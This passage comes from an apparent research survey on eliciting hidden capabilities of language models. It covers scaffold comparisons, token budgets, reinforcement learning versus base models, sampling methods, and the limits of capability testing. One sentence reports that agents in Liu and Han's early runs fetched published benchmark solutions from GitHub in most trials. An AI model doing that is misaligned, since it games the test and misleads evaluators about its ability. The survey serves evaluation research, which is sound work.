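One likely reason is that companies designed these products for users who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR also acknowledged that its versions of the products still had minor flaws, and that a variant of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in Codex. It doubted that this variant would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still be useful, but new models have recently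 doubled the horizon every three to four months.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference had borderline statistical significance. Token use differed far more, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. For someone with a fixed budget, that could matter more than a few points of success rate, because the cheaper scaffold leaves money for more attempts.

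Liu and Han ran the same scaffold more than once, a control that most such comparisons lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified each of four of the models solved, with commas separating repeated runs.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
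|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

No scaffold was best for every model. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome on a median of 13% of these problems, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of easier problems, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

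The choice of scaffold did matter for some models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 14 percentage points more of the hard problems than mini-SWE-agent did. But with Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below both other scaffolds on the larger set, apparently because it did not continue outputs that had reached their length limit. These gains and losses cancel out in an average, so a small average difference is poor evidence that no scaffold would help a particular model.

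In other comparisons, too, the choice of model usually matters more than the scaffold. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the average effects of different scaffolds ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the averages of nine models spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, over many benchmarks, the range across models is about five times as wide as the range across scaffolds.

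On the other side, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often affects performance on long tasks more than the model does. Their claim covers only models of similar strength, so it partly reflects which models they compare. When two models are nearly equal, even a modest scaffold effect is larger than the difference between them. The ratio of the two effects is therefore of little use for estimating how much a better scaffold could improve a given model's performance.

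Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences outside coding. GAIA's questions require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, one that plans before acting, and one with separate calls for planning, acting and rating. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

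The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had a different web tool from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Starace had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have left more for a planning scaffold to add. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that stronger models need less help. Starace had predicted before the experiment that they would, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

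### Scaffolds that models write

If models could write good scaffolds for themselves, an outsider would need much less skill to find one. Hao and colleagues tested a version of this by having Claude Opus 4.5 write scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5 mini. For each type of work, Opus examined full records of GPT-5 mini's attempts at about 20 sample tasks, then changed the prompts, tools, memory and procedures. On new tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2% over 13 test sets, compared with 60.1% for the best hand-designed method.

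Many of the changes were ordinary. For example, the records showed that agents often committed their edits before submitting a software fix, which left the submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2 points. In data analysis, GPT-5 mini could test a statistical model on separate data but often didn't unless the scaffold required it.

The gains reached 12.5 points on problems that use NumPy, a mathematics library, but were under 2 points on both sets of software repairs, which is less than results can vary between repeated runs. When GPT-5 mini wrote the scaffolds itself, they did worse than hand-designed ones in most domains, so some of the improvement came from Claude Opus 4.5's greater ability. That improvement still counts towards what people could find, because an outsider can buy that model's help.

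Lehmann and Vahdati had each model write its own scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. The model received documentation and a general coding tool, built a complete program for playing the games, and tried it on five of them. It then revised the program twice based on the results, without human advice. They ran this process 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, and tested every version on 20 other games whose results the models never saw.

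On those 20 games, the two revisions raised the score by 2.80 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Of the 27 scaffolds, 15 improved and 12 got worse. The average gain on the five practice games was 8.42 points, so most of the improvement did not carry over to the 20 games. One revision for GPT-5.6 Sol improved the model's use of memory and raised its score from 29 to 54. In another case, the model's score fell from 44 to 22 after it replaced linked calls with independent calls and brief notes.

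No model chose to keep its previous version, although the instructions allowed it. If the researchers had kept whichever version did best on the five practice games, the average gain on the other 20 would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). This suggests that the models were worse at deciding when to stop than at producing changes. But the researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

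The small average gain measures only the effect of revising the scaffolds. The first versions already ranged from complete failure to nearly perfect play, and scaffolds that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6. With Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest reasoning setting, the revised scaffolds averaged about 40 and Tycho scored 100. So by autumn 2026 the strongest model could write a very good scaffold for this benchmark, but people could still write much better ones for the slightly weaker Claude Opus 5.

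### Why the gains differ so much

Prior training explains part of the pattern. With METR's minimal scaffold, the base model achieved little, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions achieved six times as much. When a model can already choose a command, read the result and choose again, a complicated scaffold adds less. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) note in *Harness Engineering* that mini-SWE-agent's core is about 100 lines long and that its reported coding scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. These scores come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough.

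Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. An unfamiliar scaffold can therefore hide abilities that a model shows in its usual one. This fits OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3, since the company had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with access to its earlier reasoning.

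Lost context can also hide a model's ability. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a coding agent's context window to 20,480 tokens and compared a scaffold that kept the full conversation in order with one that shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 problems with the first scaffold and 72 with the second, which also helped three other models. The limit was much tighter than those of current models, so the gain should be smaller in ordinary use. A scaffold that preserves information helps most when the task would otherwise overflow the window or when the default scaffold discards something that later steps need.

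How much a scaffold adds also depends on feedback from the task, because a scaffold can keep the better of two attempts only if something shows which one is better. Greenblatt's search could check programs against example pairs, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds can test a theory of a game by making a move. METR's 2024 tasks accepted a single submission, which ruled out this kind of improvement. Hao and colleagues' five agents solved 184 problems between them, but a user who cannot tell which of five proposed fixes is right could not achieve that total. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes most of the benefit of good scaffolds to structured tool use and better control of exploration, both of which help an agent get and use feedback.

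Some of the measured gain comes from what people know about the test. A programmer who has watched an agent fail a benchmark can write the missing advice into the scaffold, and the score rises even if the advice is useless elsewhere. The gap between practice games and other games in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment shows that models also write such test-specific advice. In an extreme case, agents in Liu and Han's early runs had web access and fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers discarded those runs, but a less careful comparison would have credited web access with a large improvement in programming.

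A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can instead lower the score. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Neither the model nor its general strategy changed, so a first comparison between two scaffolds may mostly show which one the tester set up properly.

Lehmann and Vahdati also separated the quality of a scaffold from the ability of the model that uses it. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two weaker OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, and Sol did almost as badly as possible in scaffolds written by Claude Sonnet. So a bad scaffold can hide nearly all of a strong model's ability, and a scaffold that is good enough for a strong model may not help a weak one.

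### The overhang dispute

Some researchers believe that released models have an "AI overhang", meaning large unused abilities that a new technique could suddenly make available to everyone. Chain-of-thought prompting is the best precedent, and Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest it was not the only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise on ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent example.

The main evidence against a large overhang is that METR gained little from its work on GPT-4. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act. The small differences between coding scaffolds in 2026 also suggest this. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. If large gains were easy to find, some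 of these efforts should have produced one.

METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain". Weeks of ordinary engineering can yield little even when an untried technique would yield a lot. For example, a year of small gains from better prompts before 2022 would not have ruled out a large gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

The amount of unused ability also depends on the baseline. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by using settings that ChatGPT and Codex already had. People using those products already benefited from these settings, so this part of the gap was between the benchmark's scaffold and ordinary use. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted such general settings as fair because they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. The further rise to 100% went beyond ordinary use, so it is evidence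 of overhang, but because the games were public, it is hard to know how much would transfer to other tasks.

For coding tasks with automatic tests, the evidence favours METR's side. A competent new scaffold will probably add a few points to a model already trained as an agent, and occasionally 10 or 15 for a particular combination of model and scaffold. The overhang claim is more plausible for long tasks in unfamiliar environments, where testers may not know what information the agent needs to keep. A tester can't tell from a low score which situation applies. When OpenAI's researchers first read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the games, they also had the impression that the model was not very bright. They noticed the missing reasoning only when they examined what the scaffold had put into each call.

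## How much does a larger budget at run time add?

Someone who cannot improve a scaffold can still let it run for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than tests usually allow.

The main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models attempted command-line tasks from TerminalBench, software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, hard mathematics from FrontierMath, medical conversations from HealthBench, and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers added AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The cap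 on tokens per run ranged from 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones.

In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple ReAct loop, which compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In the first, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the run after a fully correct one. In the second, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. A separate model ended a run that kept producing the same answer.

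### How to read a curve of success against tokens

For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs).

Suppose four of ten runs succeed within 1 million tokens and two more within 10 million. The model scores 40% with the smaller cap and 60% with the larger one. The other four runs might have succeeded with 20 million tokens, or might never have succeeded. If the success rate is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the same model and scaffold can do. A success rate that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, but a different scaffold might still get past it.

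This curve cannot fall, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers was right. In the runs without feedback, neither the model nor a user would have known which answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

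### Where extra tokens helped

The table compares the score at the usual budget, or at the top of its usual range, with the score at the study's cap. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Gain | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
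| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mainly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | one or two |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

The spread in gains on FrontierMath and the exam was nearly as large as the average gain, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets on those benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, starts from a smaller budget. It reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and that going up to 5 million tokens raised it by about 22% on the exam.

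The summary does not state whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. The exam figure must be relative, because the total rise from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points on average. The software figure is probably relative too. On TerminalBench, where the models averaged about 66% at 10 million tokens, a relative rise of 25% would mean they started near 53% and gained about 13 points.

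For hacking puzzles, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This is a share of tasks, not a rise in the average success rate. All ten models in the later study were still improving at 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, so steady gains need exponentially more tokens. For example, if each doubling added 3 points, a gain of 15 points would take 32 times as many tokens.

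A run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive because evaluators must run many tasks repeatedly, but an outsider with one target can easily afford a budget that a tester would hesitate to use across a whole benchmark.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, where it cannot, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher writing as joelbkr says large budgets suit big software projects that divide into parts and machine-learning experiments that reward trying many options that are easy to test. But METR saw almost no gain from giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, and it does not yet know what limits the benefit.

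### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking puzzles. The relationship roughly followed a power law,

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b,

with b between 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI puts the cost at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers grow faster than the exponent allows, since a working week is only 40 times as long as an hour, so they are at best a rough guide.

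The Last Ones shows how a fixed token cap can rule out success on long tasks. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. With b equal to 1, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would rule out success on tasks longer than about 1 hour 40 minutes, and a cap of 10 million would rule it out beyond 6 hours 40 minutes. An agent capable of finishing the 20-hour attack would fail it under either cap, as would an agent that couldn't even begin it. Individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend, so the cut-off in a real test would be less sharp.

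*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, argues that needing more compute for larger tasks is different from getting better results by spending more on the same task. Larger tasks take an agent more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. The post predicts that the agent's cost will stay a constant fraction of the human cost until tasks approach the limit of the agent's ability, after which further progress will become much more expensive. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR likewise assumes that agents' scores usually level off sooner than people's as spending rises. If so, raising a low spending cap shows what a model could already do, but raising it repeatedly doesn't make the model more capable.

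### Why newer models gain more

A larger budget raises the estimated time horizon, especially for recent models. On AISI's hacking puzzles, the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the cause by separating three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks that allowed the comparison and greater reliability on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. Their advantage therefore came mainly from succeeding on more and harder tasks, and less from efficiency.

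AISI suggests that many models before November 2025 gained little from extra tokens because they soon lost track of their situation, planned poorly over long runs and could not recover from mistakes. Once a run had failed, more tokens only prolonged it. A model that can notice a mistake and go back can use the extra tokens to correct it.

On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models' scores rose faster with extra tokens once the models had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks, release date made little difference to how fast scores rose. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks. Where newer public models do gain faster from extra tokens, a test with a small token cap understates the newest models' abilities most.

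### One long attempt or many short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or split them across ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two options at each benchmark's cap, counting the ten short runs as a success if any of them was right.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
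| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Short runs are enough for questions that a model can answer in one go, and a new attempt may bring a different idea. But when a model works on a computer system, each step depends on earlier ones. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies fairly little from run to run, at least on a logarithmic scale. If successful runs on a task take between 6 and 9 million tokens, one run of 10 million may well succeed, while ten runs of 1 million will almost certainly all fail. The repeated-attempts formula still holds, but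 each short attempt has almost no chance of success.

The curves are smooth because each task has its own narrow range of tokens in which success becomes likely, and a larger budget reaches that range for a few more tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs of only 1 million tokens, but they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

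Restarting helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The large gain on HealthBench is also less certain, because a language model grades the answers and its scores are noisy. When a rule accepts any of ten answers above a threshold, errors that push scores up make acceptance more likely. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not of this rule.

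### How much the feedback helped

Letting a model submit again raised success on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 if it was not. Feedback also had a statistically significant but smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro, and no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

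For expert exam questions, the result without feedback is closer to ordinary use, because few users have someone at hand who already knows the answers. A programmer with a test suite does have feedback, and so does an attacker who can see whether an exploit works. All the hacking results come from runs with feedback, so they are more relevant to that attacker than to someone with an open-ended goal.

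McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold and kept it simple so that others could repeat the experiment. They left out search guided by a verifier and any mixture of long and short runs, so a user who combined a large budget with a better scaffold might do considerably better. The flat result on HealthBench could be due to a lack of medical knowledge, the noisy grader or an unsuitable scaffold. Newer models may also have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training.

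### Does training create ability or bring it out?

If many attempts can reveal what a single attempt misses, they may also show what post-training adds. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, could teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it could make the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model already finds occasionally.

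Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. On one set of mathematical problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 9.9% with a single answer and 67.2% with 256. After training on those same problems, it solved 42.5% with one answer but only 64.3% with 256. In programming and in problems with images, trained models also did better than base models with one answer and worse with many. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

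Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes, and found at least one valid solution by the base model for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. Their standard may have been lenient, because one solution they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only through two errors that cancel out. The model sums four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more reliable, since a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

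Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training stays within what the base model can already do. By contrast, they found that a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training can lose solutions. If a base model finds the right approach once in 200 attempts, and training samples eight answers per problem, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of them is right. Training may settle on a wrong approach before a right answer appears. The losses should therefore occur mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

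Other papers report that training can add new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even as the model gains abilities. When training updates were limited to problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that reads images never solved mazes beyond a certain length in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

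These results refute the claim that training can only narrow what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but they do not show that training created an ability from nothing. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that looks unsolvable may only have a rare solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite difficulty, that with enough attempts even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution. Whether a base model "contains" an ability can therefore be answered only for a stated number of attempts.

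### Getting more from a base model without a verifier

Finding one right answer among 256 requires a verifier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do without one, by drawing whole answers from a base model in proportion to

p(y)^α,

where p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y and α is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely answers much more likely relative to the rest. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, this differs from the familiar "temperature" setting, which sharpens the choice of each token separately.

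Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely endings, and with word B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. With α = 4, sharpening only the first word makes the model choose A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers makes it choose B 98% of the time, because the single B answer has a probability of 0.4 and each A answer has a probability of only 0.1.

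Computing this exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead rewrites parts of an answer many times and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities. With this method and a single final answer per problem, the base model matched and sometimes beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. The method is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a variant that ran 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token.

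*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reported less encouraging results from an October 2026 test of Karan and Du's method on Qwen3-4B-Base, using AIME problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for always taking the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. This is one small model, but the result makes sense, because favouring likely answers helps only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones. On problems that a model solves one time in ten, they often are not.

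So outsiders can get some of the benefit of reasoning training from a downloadable base model, especially with a verifier and on short problems. This works much less well for long agent tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 98%. The base model can already do each step most of the time, but if neither model can correct its mistakes, the base model would complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts and the trained model about once in three.

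## Why can testing not prove that no such prompt exists?

Every experiment described so far tried a limited set of prompts, scaffolds and budgets. One success shows that a working scaffold exists, but a model that failed might have succeeded with different instructions, more tokens or another tool. Testers can't rule out the ability by trying a few values of s, because they would have to show that R(M, s) is below r for every s.

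### Failed prompts in the early days of GPT-3

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen summarized this asymmetry by saying that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". OpenAI had just let the first outsiders use GPT-3, and some of them cited its mistakes as evidence of what language models could not do. Branwen replied that what matters is whether any prompt works, since a particular prompt can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. GPT-3 was a base model, so it might continue a bare question as if it were the start of a joke. Random sampling could also spoil an answer, and so could the way the model split words and numbers into tokens. In one case, critics had collected wrong answers through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on an altered version of the model. When another researcher put the same questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

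In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) explained why a base model may fail at something it can do. It is trained to predict what a writer would put next, and many writers are ignorant or careless, so part of its task is to reproduce their mistakes. Food at the end of a maze gives a mouse a reason to show what it can do, but a prompt gives a base model no such reason. Fine-tuning comes closer to providing one, because it adjusts the model directly towards right answers.

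OpenAI's original paper tested GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had a lot of unused ability or its extra size had added very little, and nost argued that no amount of prompting could show which. An addendum to the post partly corrected this. Other researchers had used training to optimise the prompt, which made models of GPT-3's type perform as well as BERT models of similar size. That suggests ordinary prompts had understated what these models could do, though nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

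Post-training has since made models much better at recognising what a user wants, so misunderstanding the user matters less as a cause of failure. A failed test still doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, because a test can go wrong in many other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's low first score on ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example.

### How many prompts there are

Testing every prompt is infeasible even at a length of a hundred tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰ of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ in the earlier example. The full search would be larger still, because a hundred tokens is only a short paragraph and a scaffold adds tools, stored files and further calls.

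Similar prompts often give similar results, but testers can't rely on this, as Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompts showed. If they could, one test could represent many others, and the size of this space would matter less.

### Prompts that contain a program

Some results from theoretical computer science seem to settle, without any search, whether such a prompt exists. They concern Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a current state and a table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move along the tape and which state comes next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape.

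Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a language model to run a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged. A small scaffold stored the tape and repeated four steps:

1. It fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol at the current position on the tape.
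2. It called the model.
3. It read the output for the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
4. It updated the tape and started again.

For example, in state A with a 0 on the tape, the correct output was to write 0, move right and go to state B. There are only 29 distinct cases, because one state has the same rule for both symbols. Schuurmans ran all of them with random sampling turned off, and the model got every one right. Every longer computation is a sequence of these cases, so the combined system can run any program, given enough memory.

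The scaffold arguably did part of the computing, since its code interpreted the outputs and managed the tape. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini therefore gave it less to do in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). Their model reads the first two symbols of a long string and outputs one or two symbols, which a simple loop adds to the end. With a single system prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system that works this way.

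Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a transformer, the type of network in most language models, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program as a list of simple instructions, such as writing a 1 or moving left, and the network writes out the program's steps one by one. The same finite prompt has to work for every input, and there can be infinitely many inputs, so it can't list all the answers.

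All of these results rest on idealisations. Qiu and colleagues built their network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. No company has released such a model. The experiments with Google's models used real ones but assumed unlimited memory and outputs without randomness. Schuurmans also called the behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

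The assumption about memory is fairly harmless, since laptops also have finite memory and people still call them general-purpose computers. Speed is a bigger obstacle. If a program takes a billion steps and each step needs a one-second model call, it would take about 32 years to run. A hosted model that made one mistake per million calls would make about a thousand mistakes in that run.

Even without these obstacles, we would learn very little about what a released model could do. If a programmer encodes a strong chess engine on the tape, the system will play strong chess, even in positions the programmer has never seen. It would therefore pass the earlier check that a scaffold should succeed on tasks whose solutions its writer did not know. But the skill comes from the engine's author, since the model only looks up rules and a printed 29-row table could replace it.

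That suggests a stricter check, replacing the model with something much weaker. If the system does just as well, its ability came from the prompt or the scaffold. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) first found a prompt that made a released Llama 4 model apply all 1,857 rules of another universal system. They then replaced the model with untrained networks that had random weights. These networks could not interpret an English prompt, so the researchers trained a codebook to translate the system's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the type of network, the untrained networks also applied every rule correctly.

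The researchers trained the codebook, so some of the work may have moved there. Even so, if a network had a dangerous ability whenever some input would make it perform the computation, a network of random numbers would have that ability too. Nearly every network would meet this criterion, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue instead that the failures in planning and exploration that other researchers have reported come from not finding the right prompts, rather than from inherent limits on what language models can compute. They are right about what is computable, but they give the model too much credit. In the game with five buttons, somebody could encode a standard bandit algorithm in the prompt, and the model would explore well by following it, but the knowledge of how to explore would have come from the prompt's author. In 2021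 nost similarly argued that once a person has improved an ordinary prompt by trial and error, the test measures the human and the machine together.

Lewandowski and colleagues describe training as adding "programmability", which makes a suitable prompt easier to find and is close to what this reference calls findability. A user can ask a trained model in English for a program or a plan without knowing how to write one, but would have to supply the entire algorithm to an untrained network. How much a person has to supply is therefore a much better measure of a model's ability than whether a suitable input exists.

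### Forcing a chosen token

A short prompt can control a model's next token to a surprising degree, even though it is too short to contain a chess engine. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *What's the Magic Word?* using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft. They took a passage of text and a target token, and searched for a short prompt that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. If such a prompt exists, the target is called "reachable".

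The researchers used passages from Wikipedia and prompts of up to ten tokens. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small models by current standards.

| Target token | Share of targets that a prompt could force |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | over 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

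Some of the tokens ranked least likely to come next became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token's original rank was also a poor guide to how long a prompt it needed. Testers therefore can't rule out an output just because the model gives it a very low probability under ordinary prompts.

The 46% is itself only a lower bound. In the other cases, the search programs found no suitable prompt, but one may still exist. To show that an output is out of reach, Bhargava and colleagues needed a mathematical argument about the weights. They proved that a prompt of k tokens cannot bring about a given output of a single attention layer if

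D > kγ.

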